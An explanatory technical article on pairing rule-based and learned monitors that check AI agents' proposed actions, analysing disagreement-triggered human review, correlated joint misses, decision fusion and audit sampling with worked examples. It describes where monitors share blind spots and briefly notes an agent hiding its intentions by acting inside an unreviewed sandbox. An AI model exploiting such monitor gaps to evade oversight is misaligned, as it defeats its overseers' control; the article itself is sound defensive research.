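# Disagreement between rule-based and learned safety monitors as a signal to review an AI agent's action

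## Two monitors, four outcomes and the decision to ask a person

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can change files, query databases or send messages. Each step it proposes, such as a shell command, a database query or a web request, is an agent action. Most agent actions are harmless, but a few delete data that nobody can restore or send private records to strangers, so developers use monitors. A monitor automatically checks a proposed action before it runs, and either flags it as risky or clears it.

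A rule-based monitor and a learned monitor will sometimes give different verdicts on the same action. Because human reviewers have limited time, one proposal is to have them review only the actions on which the monitors disagree and let the software decide the rest. Whether disagreement is a reliable signal for review depends on how each monitor fails, and above all on how often both fail on the same action.

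### Written rules and trained models

A rule-based monitor applies written conditions to an action and always gives the same verdict on the same input, so anyone who knows the conditions can predict the verdict. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) lists some of the conditions that OpenAI applies to Codex, its coding agent. One rule lets the agent view or list proposed code changes on GitHub without approval if the opening words of the command match a pattern. The network policy blocks requests to pastebin.com, a site for sharing text, allows requests to OpenAI's own domains, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

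A learned monitor is a trained model that judges whether an action is risky. It may be a classifier trained for this purpose or a prompted general language model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a prompted model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and judges whether the user authorized the action. In an example adapted from the company's incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code base), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. The monitor should block this command because the user may have meant only the local copies. If the user had named the remote branches, the same command would have been fine. A rule that checks only the command's text cannot distinguish these cases, because the difference is in what the user said.

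Either monitor can flag a harmless action (a false alarm) or clear a risky one (a miss). Anthropic found that its own monitor flagged 0.4% of harmless actions in real internal traffic and cleared 17% of 52 risky actions collected from real sessions. The share of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are risky. If 10 actions in 10,000 are risky, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% produces about 40 false alarms and at most 10 correct flags.

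### What makes two monitors heterogeneous

Two monitors are heterogeneous when they differ in something that shapes their errors. The most obvious such difference is method. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a checker with eight written rules on records of agent runs containing six types of fault. The checker caught every fault of four types and none of the other two types, because no rule covered the required order of tools or examined the agent's written reply. A language model can evaluate the reply, but it may also misjudge a case that a rule would always get right. Adding rules closes such gaps but also causes more episodes to be flagged. A rule written afterwards caught all 50 faults of one missing type with no false alarms on clean runs, but it also flagged 27 of 47 agent episodes that the original checker had passed.

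Monitors can also receive different inputs. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, describe a payment desk where rules check the amount against a limit and the account number against a block list. A language model reads the free-text purpose line, where a fraudster may have written that the chief executive approved the transfer by phone and that nobody should call back. Neither monitor has the inputs it would need to do the other's check.

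Different authors and training data are harder to establish. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), a set of safeguards from Oracle, runs its model-based checks on a different model from the one that drives the agent. At the level of the whole system, however, its coded and model-based checks both draw on a charter that states each agent's role and limits. An OpenAI model wrote the charters for the experiments. An omission in a charter could therefore affect both kinds of check, even though their methods differ.

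### One export command

Suppose someone in a personnel office asks an agent how many people work in each department. The agent proposes to run `pg_dump --table=employees hr` and save the output to a shared folder. The command copies the entire employees table, including home addresses and salaries. The rule-based monitor flags any export that names a table on its list of sensitive tables. The learned monitor receives the request and the command, and judges whether the export fits what the user wanted.

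Both monitors flag the action here, because the table is on the list and a full copy of the personnel records is far more than is needed for a head count.

If the user had asked for exactly this copy, in this folder, before a software upgrade, the rules would still flag the command because the table name matches their list, but the learned monitor would probably clear it. That looks like a false alarm by the rules. The same pair of verdicts can also occur when the learned monitor misses a real danger. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the danger but then took an earlier remark by the user as consent, although the remark did not cover the action.

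If the agent exports `staff_copy`, a table that holds the same addresses but isn't on any list, the rules have nothing to match and only the learned monitor flags the export. The learned monitor can infer from the table's name and the user's request that the copy contains more than the user needs.

Both monitors correctly clear an export of the product catalogue. They may also both clear an export of `tmp_17`, a table that a colleague filled with salary data last week, if the user asks for it by name. The name is not on the rule-based monitor's list, and the command matches the request exactly. Neither monitor receives the information that the table contains salary data, which is the only thing that makes the export risky.

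A disagreement occurs when one monitor flags an action and the other clears it, as with the backup and `staff_copy`. The export of `tmp_17` is a joint miss, which is a risky action that both monitors clear. Its entry in the monitors' records looks just like the one for the product catalogue.

In practice, a monitor sometimes gives no verdict, because a model call times out or the software cannot parse the reply. Handschuh and colleagues found one system at a programming contest that recorded an unreachable judge as a "yes" and another that recorded an unreadable reply as "clean". Either mistake can make the monitors appear to agree that an action is safe when one of them gave no verdict.

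### Three ways to act on a pair of verdicts

Under review on disagreement, the system blocks an action when both monitors flag it, runs it when both clear it, and asks a person when only one flags it. Handschuh and colleagues describe a similar rule for several models that answer the same question, in which disagreements are labeled "unclear" and sent to another model or a person instead of being settled by a coin toss. They also give the main practical objection, which is that handing every disagreement at their payment desk to a person "floods the desk".

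The number of disagreements a person has to review will vary a great deal. *AskALCF* (2026), a study of a help desk for supercomputer users, compared a tree of written rules with a language model. Each assigned a cause to the same 2,169 conversation turns, and they differed on 354 (16.3%). The task was to diagnose faults using several possible labels, so the figure does not carry over to safety monitors, which clear most actions, but it does show that disagreement need not be rare. The model's stated confidence did not help narrow down the cases, because it was often highest where the model and the rules already agreed.

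A second policy uses no reviewer and always takes the stricter verdict. Kachuee and colleagues rank four responses from strictest to mildest (block, ask the user to confirm, send the agent feedback, allow) and apply the strictest that any safeguard returns. If the monitors can only flag or clear an action, a single flag blocks it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) adopts a one-sided version, in which a rejection by fixed code overrides a model's approval.

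Following the stricter verdict combines the false alarms of both monitors. Handschuh and colleagues therefore recommend the policy only where a wrong stop does much less harm than a wrong release, and warn against it where stopping an action is itself harmful, as with a withheld emergency call. Review on disagreement instead sends the disputed actions to a person. A perfect reviewer would release the harmless ones and still stop every risky action that the stricter verdict stops, but a careless reviewer would release some of the risky ones too.

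Many systems instead consult the learned monitor only where the rules are undecided. The rules then need three possible results, because an action that a rule permits can skip the learned monitor, while one that is merely not forbidden must go to it. Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code describes such an order. Rules that allow, deny or demand a prompt take effect at once, apart from some listed exceptions. Read-only actions and most edits in the working directory then run without review, and nearly everything else goes to the learned monitor. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) also reserves model validation for some actions in its sample policy. Destructive shell commands get both a fixed rule and a model's assessment, whereas large payments get only a fixed rule. This arrangement saves money and time because the system calls the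 model only for cases the rules leave open.

The table compares the policies by the verdicts that the two monitors would give if both ran on every action.

| Verdicts if both monitors ran | Review on disagreement | Stricter verdict | Learned monitor only where rules are undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | Block | Block | Block, without running the model |
| Only the rules flag | Ask a person | Block | Block, without running the model |
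| Only the learned monitor flags | Ask a person | Block | Run if a rule permits the action; block if no rule applies |
| Both clear | Run | Run | Run |

The bottom row is the same throughout. Whatever a designer decides about disagreements, a joint miss runs.

A further weakness of the right-hand column is that some disagreements leave no record to learn from, because the system does not produce both verdicts for every action. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, an enclosed environment with fixed limits on files and network access. The learned reviewer examined only the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After those denials, the agent found a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.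 These numbers don't show how many of the 9,280 the reviewer would have flagged. Trębacz and colleagues caution that a model hiding its intentions might act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer would not examine its actions.

Loose rules leave a larger share of actions unexamined. The same team found that a sizable minority of users inside the company had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Anthropic suspends such broad permissions when its learned monitor is switched on, because otherwise the monitor would never receive the commands that could do the most damage.

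### Disagreement as a trigger in current work

A system can also call on a person without comparing verdicts. The learned guard in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) returns "execute", "ask" or "refuse" on its own. In at least one recent benchmark, though, disagreement between judges does send cases to people. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, September 2026) tests how safely agents behave over long interactions, using more than 2,500 recorded trajectories (complete sequences of messages, tool calls and their effects). Fixed checks on permissions and on changes to the environment run first, and language-model judges assess only what those checks leave unresolved. A trajectory goes to human review when judges "assign materially different outcomes", when their confidence is low, or when the evidence remains otherwise ambiguous. The reviewer receives the disputed part of the trajectory, the policy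 that applies, and each judge's label and confidence.

This closely resembles the policy described above, except that the disagreement is between learned judges rather than between rules and a model. The judges also assess the trajectory only after it has finished, when it is too late to stop any action.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) comes closer to the case of a single proposed action. Lu proposes "diverse supervisors" for the environments in which developers test agents. The supervisors may use different models, evidence or methods of assessment, and they can judge the action separately before anyone compares their findings. Controls outside the agent's reach then allow the action, block it or pause it for a person to review. Lu warns that "agreement alone does not establish safety", because supervisors may rely on the same incorrect information or overlook the same risks, as in the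 export of `tmp_17`.

*BLINDSPOT* also gives a first idea of how often these outcomes occur. Measured against the benchmark's final labels, fixed checks alone missed 7% of unsafe trajectories, judges alone missed 11%, and the two together missed 3%. If the 3% were the trajectories that both missed, the checks would have missed another 4% that the judges caught, and the judges another 8% that the checks caught, so the two would have disagreed on 12% of unsafe trajectories. This is only a rough guide, because the combined pipeline does more than pool two complete sets of verdicts. A more serious problem is that the labels come from the full pipeline itself, including human review, so any unsafe trajectory that the pipeline labelled safe counts as safe in these figures.

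Evaluating any pair of monitors therefore requires counting how many of the risky actions they disagree on and how many they both miss. A person has a chance to stop the actions in the first group, but those in the second run without anyone being asked.

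## What probability theory says a disagreement can show

How often two monitors disagree depends on how often each is wrong and on how often both are wrong about the same action. Suppose the rule-based monitor gives the wrong verdict on a share e₁ of all actions and the learned monitor on a share e₂, counting misses and false alarms alike. Only two verdicts are possible, so the monitors disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, and agree when both are right or both are wrong. The rule-based monitor is wrong alone on e₁ − P(both wrong) of the actions, and the learned monitor on e₂ − P(both wrong). Adding these gives the disagreement rate:

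disagreement rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2 × P(both wrong)

In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derive the same identity, written as a rate of agreement.

Every disagreement therefore proves that exactly one monitor is wrong, but not which one. Agreement proves much less, because if the monitors never disagree, e₁, e₂ and P(both wrong) must be equal, but they could all be 0%, 5% or 50%. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) states that two experts who disagree on the same test cannot both be fully correct, but that if they agree completely, no combination of scores can be ruled out.

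The identity also sets a minimum on the pair's errors. P(both wrong) cannot be negative, so e₁ + e₂ is at least the disagreement rate, and at least one monitor must have an error rate of at least half that. If two monitors disagree on 4% of actions, we can conclude without knowing the right answers that at least one of them is wrong on at least 2%. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) develops this kind of reasoning into alarms for AI judges, which go off only when at least one judge must have fallen below a required standard.

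Such alarms produce no false positives, but they can miss a lot. In one of Corrada-Emmanuel's examples, GPT-4 and a group of human graders each compared 25 pairs of model answers. The counts of each grader's verdicts were enough to trigger alarms set above about 46% accuracy but not lower ones, even though GPT-4's actual accuracy on ties, its worst category, was about 14%.

Madani, Pennock and Flake reach a similar result in *Co-Validation* for pairs of models trained by the same method. Disagreement gives a lower bound on the models' error, but the bound can be far below the true error when they make the same mistakes. Their extreme case is a training method that always produces a model giving the same answer to every input. The equivalent for safety monitors would be a pair that clears every action. If one action in a thousand is risky, these monitors would always agree and be right 99.9%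 of the time, but they would miss every risky action.

Jiang and Baek (2022) point out in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* that two models with the same error rate can disagree at any rate from zero to twice that error rate. But when they trained a network twice on the same data with different random seeds, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate. For yes-or-no verdicts, a disagreement rate equal to the error rate would imply that each model shares half its errors with the other.

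### One hundred risky actions in 100,000

To see what these relations mean for a reviewer, suppose that 100 of 100,000 agent actions are risky, a base rate of 0.1%. The rules catch 60 of the risky actions and falsely flag 1% of the harmless ones. The learned monitor catches 85 and falsely flags 0.5%, rates close to those Anthropic found for its own monitor. Suppose also that false alarms are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one monitor doesn't change the probability of one from the other.

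If misses are also independent, the learned monitor misses 15% of the 40 risky actions that the rules miss, so both monitors miss 6. The other counts are calculated the same way.

| Verdicts | Risky actions | Harmless actions | Share that are risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 51 | 5 | 91% |
| Only the learned monitor flags | 34 | 495 | 6.4% |
| Only the rules flag | 9 | 994 | 0.9% |
| Both clear | 6 | 98,406 | 0.006% |

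The monitors disagree on about 1,530 actions, of which 43 (2.8%) are risky. This is 28 times the base rate, so a reviewer who reads the disagreements finds far more risky actions than one who reads the same number of actions at random.

Disagreement is still weaker evidence of risk than a flag from either monitor alone. The learned monitor flags about 585 actions, of which 14.5% are risky, compared with 5.7% of the actions the rules flag. Disagreement does worse because it excludes the actions that both monitors flag, which are the most likely to be risky. A system that sends disagreements to a reviewer has already blocked those actions, so the reviewer gets the harder cases that remain.

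The 2.8% also depends heavily on the base rate. If half the actions in a test set were risky, 97% of the same two monitors' disagreements would involve risky actions. Test sets often contain a far higher share of risky cases than real traffic does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. The paper also tested a detector that scored 0.879 on a common measure of how well it ranks attacks above normal behavior, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 2% of the samples were attacks, only 7.6% of the detector's flags were correct.

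### When the misses overlap

Independent misses are a convenient assumption, but some risky actions are hard for any monitor to recognize, so the real overlap is likely to be larger. The error correlation φ measures how much larger. If m₁ and m₂ are the shares of risky actions that the two monitors miss, then

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + φ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this formula to safeguards meant to stop users from tricking a language model into giving harmful answers. Under independence, φ is 0 and only the first term is left. In the example, m₁ is 0.40 and m₂ is 0.15. The first term is 0.06 and the square root is about 0.175, so a φ of 0.4 adds 0.07 and raises joint misses from 6 to 13.

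The learned monitor misses only 15 risky actions, so the two monitors can share at most 15 misses, which limits φ to 0.51 for this pair. The minimum is −0.34, when they share no misses. As Alotaibi and Ahmed note, φ can reach 1 only when both monitors have the same miss rate, and this makes raw values hard to compare between pairs. For this pair, a φ of 0.4 is more than three quarters of the maximum.

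| Overlap of misses | φ | Joint misses | Risky actions in disagreements | Risky actions both flag | Share of disagreements that are risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.34 | 0 | 55 | 45 | 3.6% |
| Independent | 0 | 6 | 43 | 51 | 2.8% |
| Correlated | 0.4 | 13 | 29 | 58 | 1.9% |
| Greatest possible | 0.51 | 15 | 25 | 60 | 1.7% |

Each additional joint miss removes two risky actions from the disagreements. The monitors still catch 60 and 85 risky actions respectively, so they must both catch one more action for each additional one they both miss. Raising φ from 0 to 0.4 therefore adds 7 joint misses and removes 14 risky actions from the reviewer's queue.

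The number of disagreements falls only from about 1,530 to about 1,520, because nearly 1,490 are false alarms in either case. Chance alone would typically move a count this size by about 40 from one batch of actions to the next, so someone watching only this number would not notice the change.

The correlation between the two monitors' errors over all 100,000 actions would also hide the problem. With φ = 0.4 among the risky actions, this overall correlation is only about 0.02, because nearly all errors are false alarms and the false alarms are independent. To learn about joint misses, a developer has to measure φ on risky actions only.

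The formula also requires both monitors to judge the same action in the same form. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that it does not directly describe safeguards that run one after another, where an earlier one may change what a later one receives. The formula also does not predict whether an attacker who targets the whole system will succeed, since such an attacker can look for actions that get past both monitors.

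The learned monitor is worth having even when φ is high. At φ = 0.4, it still flags 27 of the 40 risky actions that the rules miss.

### Which monitor raised the flag

Reviewing an action whenever the monitors disagree treats the two kinds of disagreement alike, although they differ greatly as evidence of risk. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is the share of risky actions that receive a given pair of verdicts, divided by the share of harmless actions that do.

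If the monitors' misses are independent, the learned monitor alone flags 34% of risky actions and 0.495% of harmless ones, so it is about 69 times as likely to be the only one flagging when an action is risky. The rules alone flag 9% of risky actions and 0.995% of harmless ones, a ratio of about 9. Multiplying each ratio by the odds of risk before any verdict, here 1 to 999, gives the odds that a disputed action is risky. A reviewer would read about 16 actions flagged only by the learned monitor to find a risky one, and about 111 flagged only by the rules.

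Correlated misses widen the gap. At φ = 0.4, the ratio for the learned monitor's lone flags falls only to 55, while the ratio for the rules' lone flags falls to 2. The rules now miss 13 of the 15 risky actions that the learned monitor misses, so they catch only 2 alone. A reviewer would have to read nearly 1,000 lone rule flags to find those 2. If the misses overlap as much as possible, the rules catch none of the 15.

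For some rules, it would be a mistake to stop sending lone flags to a person, or to send only a sample, because the ratio also depends on the false-alarm rate. If the rules in the example falsely flagged 1 harmless action in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the ratio for their lone flags would be about 900 with independent misses and about 200 at φ = 0.4. A flag from a narrow rule that almost never fires by mistake deserves attention even when the learned monitor clears the action.

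### The best way to combine two verdicts

Engineers faced the same problem with radar and other sensors, where several detectors each report whether they have found a target. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, worked out the best way to combine these reports when the detectors are fixed. Their rule weights each report based on the detector's error rates, adds up the weights and compares the total with a threshold.

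The weight is the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio. For a flag, the ratio is the monitor's catch rate divided by its false-alarm rate. For a clearance, it is the monitor's miss rate divided by the share of harmless actions it clears. In the example, a flag from the rules adds 4.1 and a clearance subtracts 0.9. A flag from the learned monitor adds 5.1 and a clearance subtracts 1.9. The total is 9.2 when both flag the action, 4.2 when only the learned monitor does, 2.2 when only the rules do, and −2.8 when both clear it.

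The threshold depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the aim is to make the fewest wrong decisions, the threshold here is the logarithm of 999, or 6.9. Only actions that both monitors flag exceed it, and the system should run every disputed action, since well over 90% of them are harmless. Stopping a disputed action makes sense only if a miss is much worse than a needless stop. If the monitors' misses are independent, a miss must be at least 15 times as bad to justify blocking an action that only the learned monitor flags, and about 110 times as bad for one that only the rules flag.

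*Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions under which the rule is optimal. The error rates must be known, and the verdicts must be independent of each other once we know whether the target is present. For monitors, this means that misses must be independent among risky actions, and false alarms must be independent among harmless ones. Even then, the rule only makes the best use of the verdicts. Any other information a monitor had, such as how borderline the case was, has already been lost.

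Wrongly assuming that the monitors' misses are uncorrelated can lead a designer to block actions when doing so isn't worthwhile. If misses are uncorrelated, blocking actions that only the rule-based monitor flags is worthwhile when a miss is more than 110 times as bad as a needless stop. At φ = 0.4, that threshold rises to about 500. A designer who assumes no correlation and considers a miss 200 times as bad would block these actions, expecting to stop 9 risky ones along with 994 harmless ones. The system would stop only 2 risky actions, too few to justify the needless stops by the designer's own standard.

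Later work extended the rule to dependent reports. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) adds terms for the correlations between detectors, and its rule reduces to Chair and Varshney's when those correlations are all zero. In *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (2018), a rule that models the dependence detects targets significantly better than the original rule when signals or measurement noise are correlated.

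*Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) reports that finding the best detectors and the best way to combine them together is generally intractable when their observations are dependent. Combining two existing monitors is much easier because there are only four possible pairs of verdicts. A developer with enough labeled actions could count how often each pair occurs among risky and harmless actions instead of using the formula. Getting these labels is difficult, especially for risky actions that both monitors cleared.

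Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, proved that a system combining two independent detectors with the same error rates cannot, from their verdicts alone, catch more targets than one detector would without also raising more false alarms. Suppose each detector catches a share q of targets. To keep the false-alarm rate of a single detector, the system must flag every case that both flag and a random half of the cases where they disagree. It then catches q² + ½ × 2q(1 − q) of targets, which equals q. With three or more such detectors, a system can catch more targets at the same false-alarm rate.

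For the unequal pair in the example, the best policy at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% is to flag an action whenever the learned monitor does and ignore the rules. Using the rules as well can catch more bad actions only by adding false alarms, unless someone with more information looks at the disputed actions. Reviewing disagreements is useful because the reviewer supplies that information, for example by opening `staff_copy` and seeing the home addresses.

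### Estimating joint misses from the overlap

Harmful actions that both monitors miss go unseen, but their number can sometimes be estimated from the ones the monitors catch, using a method called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to count animals. They mark the animals they catch on one day, then check what share of the catch on another day is already marked. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems that do research, includes a task that applies the method to documents. The solver must estimate how many unique documents a collection holds from the overlap between its sources.

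For monitors, a person has to check every flagged action and confirm which ones are risky. With independent misses, the rules have caught 51 of the learned monitor's 85 risky actions, or 60%. If the rules catch 60% of all risky actions too, then the 60 they caught must be 60% of the total:

60 × 85 / 51 = 100

The monitors together caught 94 different risky actions, so 6 are missing, which is correct.

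The calculation works only because the rules catch the same share of the learned monitor's catches as of all risky actions. When the monitors tend to miss the same actions, the actions one catches are easier than average for the other, so the estimated total is too low. At φ = 0.4 the overlap is 58, and the estimated total is 60 × 85 / 58, or about 88. The monitors together caught 87, so the estimate implies about 1 joint miss, but there are 13. At the greatest possible overlap, the estimate implies no joint misses, but there are 15.

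The error therefore goes in the dangerous direction, because the more misses the monitors share, the more their catches overlap and the more complete their coverage appears. If they shared no misses, the method would instead overestimate, giving 13 joint misses when there were none.

Capture-recapture can greatly underestimate how many errors two AI reviewers both miss. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), language models looked for errors in a set of documents with 150 known errors. One review from each of two models together found 85 errors, 35 of which appeared in both reviews. However the other 50 were split between the reviews, capture-recapture would estimate a total of at most about 103 errors, with at most 18 missed by both. The true number was 65. The size of this gap may not carry over to agent actions, because these were errors in documents and an automated matcher decided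 which ones a review had found.

### Other estimates without labels

Adding a third monitor can help if the monitors' errors are independent. Platanios and colleagues show that when three classifiers make independent errors and each is right more than half the time, all three error rates can be calculated from how often each pair agrees. The three agreement rates give three equations for the three unknown error rates. If the errors are not independent, the rates at which each pair and all three err together are also unknown. That makes seven unknowns, but the observations give only four equations. Each additional classifier increases this shortfall by one.

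Platanios and colleagues get around this by choosing, among all the solutions that fit, the one with the least dependence between errors. On two real data sets, their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true values. That is impressive for most uses, but a few percentage points is more than the rates in the example, where the learned monitor has an overall error rate of about 0.5% and both monitors miss the same 13 actions in 100,000. Their method also assumes that the errors are as close to independent as the data allow, and how much the errors depend on each other is much of what a developer would want to find out.

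Independence over all actions is a stricter condition than independence among risky ones. In the example's independent case, both monitors are wrong on 11 actions, while multiplying their overall error rates would give about 5. The overlap is larger because both monitors have much higher error rates on risky actions than on harmless ones. *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, by Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, proves limits on the error of two classifiers from their agreement, but Platanios and colleagues point out that these limits also assume independent errors.

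Doctors face a similar problem, because they often have to evaluate a diagnostic test without a perfect test to compare it with. Evans (2022), in *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*, adapts the medical methods to classifiers. One version uses two classifiers and two unlabeled data sets to estimate six quantities: each classifier's catch rate, each classifier's rate of correctly clearing harmless cases, and the base rate in each data set. Each data set provides three independent counts, so the two together are just enough to estimate all six. Allowing for a correlation between the classifiers' misses and another between their false alarms adds two more unknowns. Estimating those would require information from elsewhere, and there may not be much of it for a new kind of agent.

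### How many cleared actions a person would have to read

The direct way to find joint misses is a random audit, in which a person reviews a random sample of the actions that both monitors cleared. No assumption about φ is needed, but the cost is high. At φ = 0.4 there are about 98,420 such actions and 13 of them are risky. If the reviewer reads n of them, the probability that all 13 escape is about

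(1 − n / 98,420)¹³

For a 95% chance of finding at least one risky action, the chance of finding none must be no more than 0.05. The reviewer then has to read 20.6% of the cleared actions, or about 20,000. At a minute each, that takes more than 330 hours, assuming the reviewer recognizes every risky action they read.

Reading all the disagreements takes about 1,520 reviews and finds 29 risky actions. A random audit of the same size would have only an 18% chance of finding at least one risky action that both monitors missed. A developer who wants a small team to stop as many risky actions as possible will therefore have it review disagreements, but will learn almost nothing about the risky actions both monitors miss.

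Finding one joint miss is not enough to estimate how many there are. If misses were independent and only 6 of the cleared actions were risky, the same audit of 20,000 would still find at least one about 75% of the time. Distinguishing 6 joint misses from 13 with confidence would take a much larger sample. Finding none is more informative, because it makes 13 or more joint misses unlikely.

The share of cleared actions that a reviewer must read falls as the total number of actions grows, because the required sample depends mainly on how common joint misses are among cleared actions and very little on the total. If the system handled a million actions with the same rates, a reviewer would need to read about 22,000 of the cleared actions, or about 2%. A large operator could spread the reading over months, as long as the monitors and the agent's work did not change much in that time.

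Narrowing the pool also helps. *MCPHunt* (2026) tests whether agents carry sensitive data from one connected tool to another, using a detector that looks for exact copies of planted secrets. To see what this detector misses, the study drew a random sample of 150 from the 698 runs in risky settings where the agent had read sensitive data and the detector had flagged nothing. If 13 of those 698 runs contained a leak, a sample of 150 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one, and would require less than a hundredth of the reading in the 100,000-action example.

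The saving comes from leaving out runs in which the agent never touched sensitive data, so the result doesn't apply to other kinds of danger. *MCPHunt* also used a language model instead of a person to do the reading. The model could look for paraphrased and partial leaks that exact matching would never find, but another model auditing a learned monitor might miss the same actions the monitor missed.

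## Models of why separately built systems fail on the same cases

The worked example used several values of φ but didn't explain why two monitors would miss the same cases. A common origin, such as the same author or training data, can cause this. But in the 1980s, engineers who wanted to run several versions of a program side by side, so that one could cover for another's faults, found that even separately written versions tend to fail on the same inputs. Three mathematical models, each building on the one before, explain why this happens and when it might not.

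### Some cases are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined everyone who might write a program to a given specification. θ(x) is the share of their programs that would fail on input x. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call θ the difficulty function.

For monitors, the population is every monitor developers might have built for the same job, x is a risky action, and failing means clearing that action. Exporting the full `employees` table has a low θ because almost any sensible monitor would flag it. Exporting `tmp_17`, whose contents neither monitor could see, has a θ near 1.

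Suppose two developers each build a monitor without communicating. On a particular action x, each monitor misses with probability θ(x), and neither result affects the other, so both miss with probability θ(x)². The joint miss rate is the average of θ² over all risky actions. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

P(both miss) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average miss rate, and its square is the joint miss rate that independence would give. The variance of θ measures how much difficulty differs between actions, and it can't be negative. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the versions fail independently only if θ is the same for every input that can occur.

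One illustration uses two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If both coins are always under the same condition, and each condition is equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent, because tails on one coin makes the 60% condition more likely, and so makes tails on the other more likely. In the same way, a miss by one monitor is evidence that the action is hard to judge, which makes a miss by the other more likely.

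The effect is much larger when difficulty varies more. Suppose that 90% of risky actions have θ = 0.02 and 10% have θ = 0.8. Each monitor then misses 9.8% of risky actions on average, and the joint miss rate is

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.8² ≈ 6.4%

If the monitors failed independently, the probability that both miss an action would be 0.098², or about 1.0%. Here φ, as defined earlier, is about 0.62. When one monitor misses an action, the other also misses it 66% of the time, even though the developers never spoke to each other.

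The problem remains even when miss rates are low. Eckhardt and Lee also considered a hypothetical population in which nearly 99% of inputs cause no failures and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of versions to fail. A single version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on about 4 inputs in 100 million. Under Eckhardt and Lee's distribution, they fail together on about 6 in a million, roughly 145 times as many.

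### Which risky actions cause disagreement

In this model, two separately built monitors disagree on an action with probability 2θ(1 − θ), which peaks at 50% when θ is 0.5 and falls toward zero as θ approaches 1. Disagreement is therefore most likely to pick out actions of middling difficulty. In the example, 100 of the 1,000 risky actions are hard. The monitors both miss 64 of these, disagree on 32 and both flag 4. If θ for the hard actions were 0.95, both would miss about 90 and they would disagree on fewer than 10.

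Improving the monitors can make disagreement rarer without removing many joint misses. Suppose the developers fix every miss among the 900 easy actions but none among the hard ones. Each monitor's miss rate falls from 9.8% to 8%, and disagreements on risky actions fall from 67 to 32. Joint misses stay at about 64. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

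Difficulty can vary between cases even when the faults are unrelated. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a mechanism called error masking. If a program raises an alarm when any of several conditions holds, a fault in one check has no effect when another condition triggers the alarm. Rule-based monitors often work this way, flagging an action when any rule matches.

Suppose 80% of risky actions have an obvious warning sign that both monitors always catch. On the other 20%, each monitor relies on a check that fails a tenth of the time, independently of the other monitor's check. Each monitor then misses 2% of all risky actions, and both miss 0.2%. This is five times the 0.04% expected if their misses were independent across all risky actions, because both monitors' misses fall within the same 20%.

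### Two methods with different hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that both versions come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions built by different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

P(both miss) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

Here a covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the same actions tend to be hard for both methods. If actions that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, it is negative, and joint misses are rarer than under independence.

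Rules and trained models plausibly differ in this way on some actions. The export of `staff_copy` is harder for the rules, while an export of `employees` is harder for the model when a user's earlier remark only seems to permit it.

To continue the example, suppose method B also has θ = 0.02 for 90% of risky actions and 0.8 for the rest, but its hard actions are different ones. Each action is now hard for A only, hard for B only, or easy for both, and the joint miss rate is

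0.1 × 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.02² ≈ 0.35%

This rate is about a third of the rate expected under independence and less than a fifteenth of the rate for two monitors built by the same method. The benefit shrinks quickly if some actions are hard for both methods, as the table shows for 1,000 risky actions.

| Share of A's hard actions that are also hard for B | φ | Joint misses | Disagreements |
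|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.07 | 4 | 189 |
| One in ten | 0 | 10 | 177 |
| Half | 0.28 | 34 | 128 |
| All | 0.62 | 64 | 67 |

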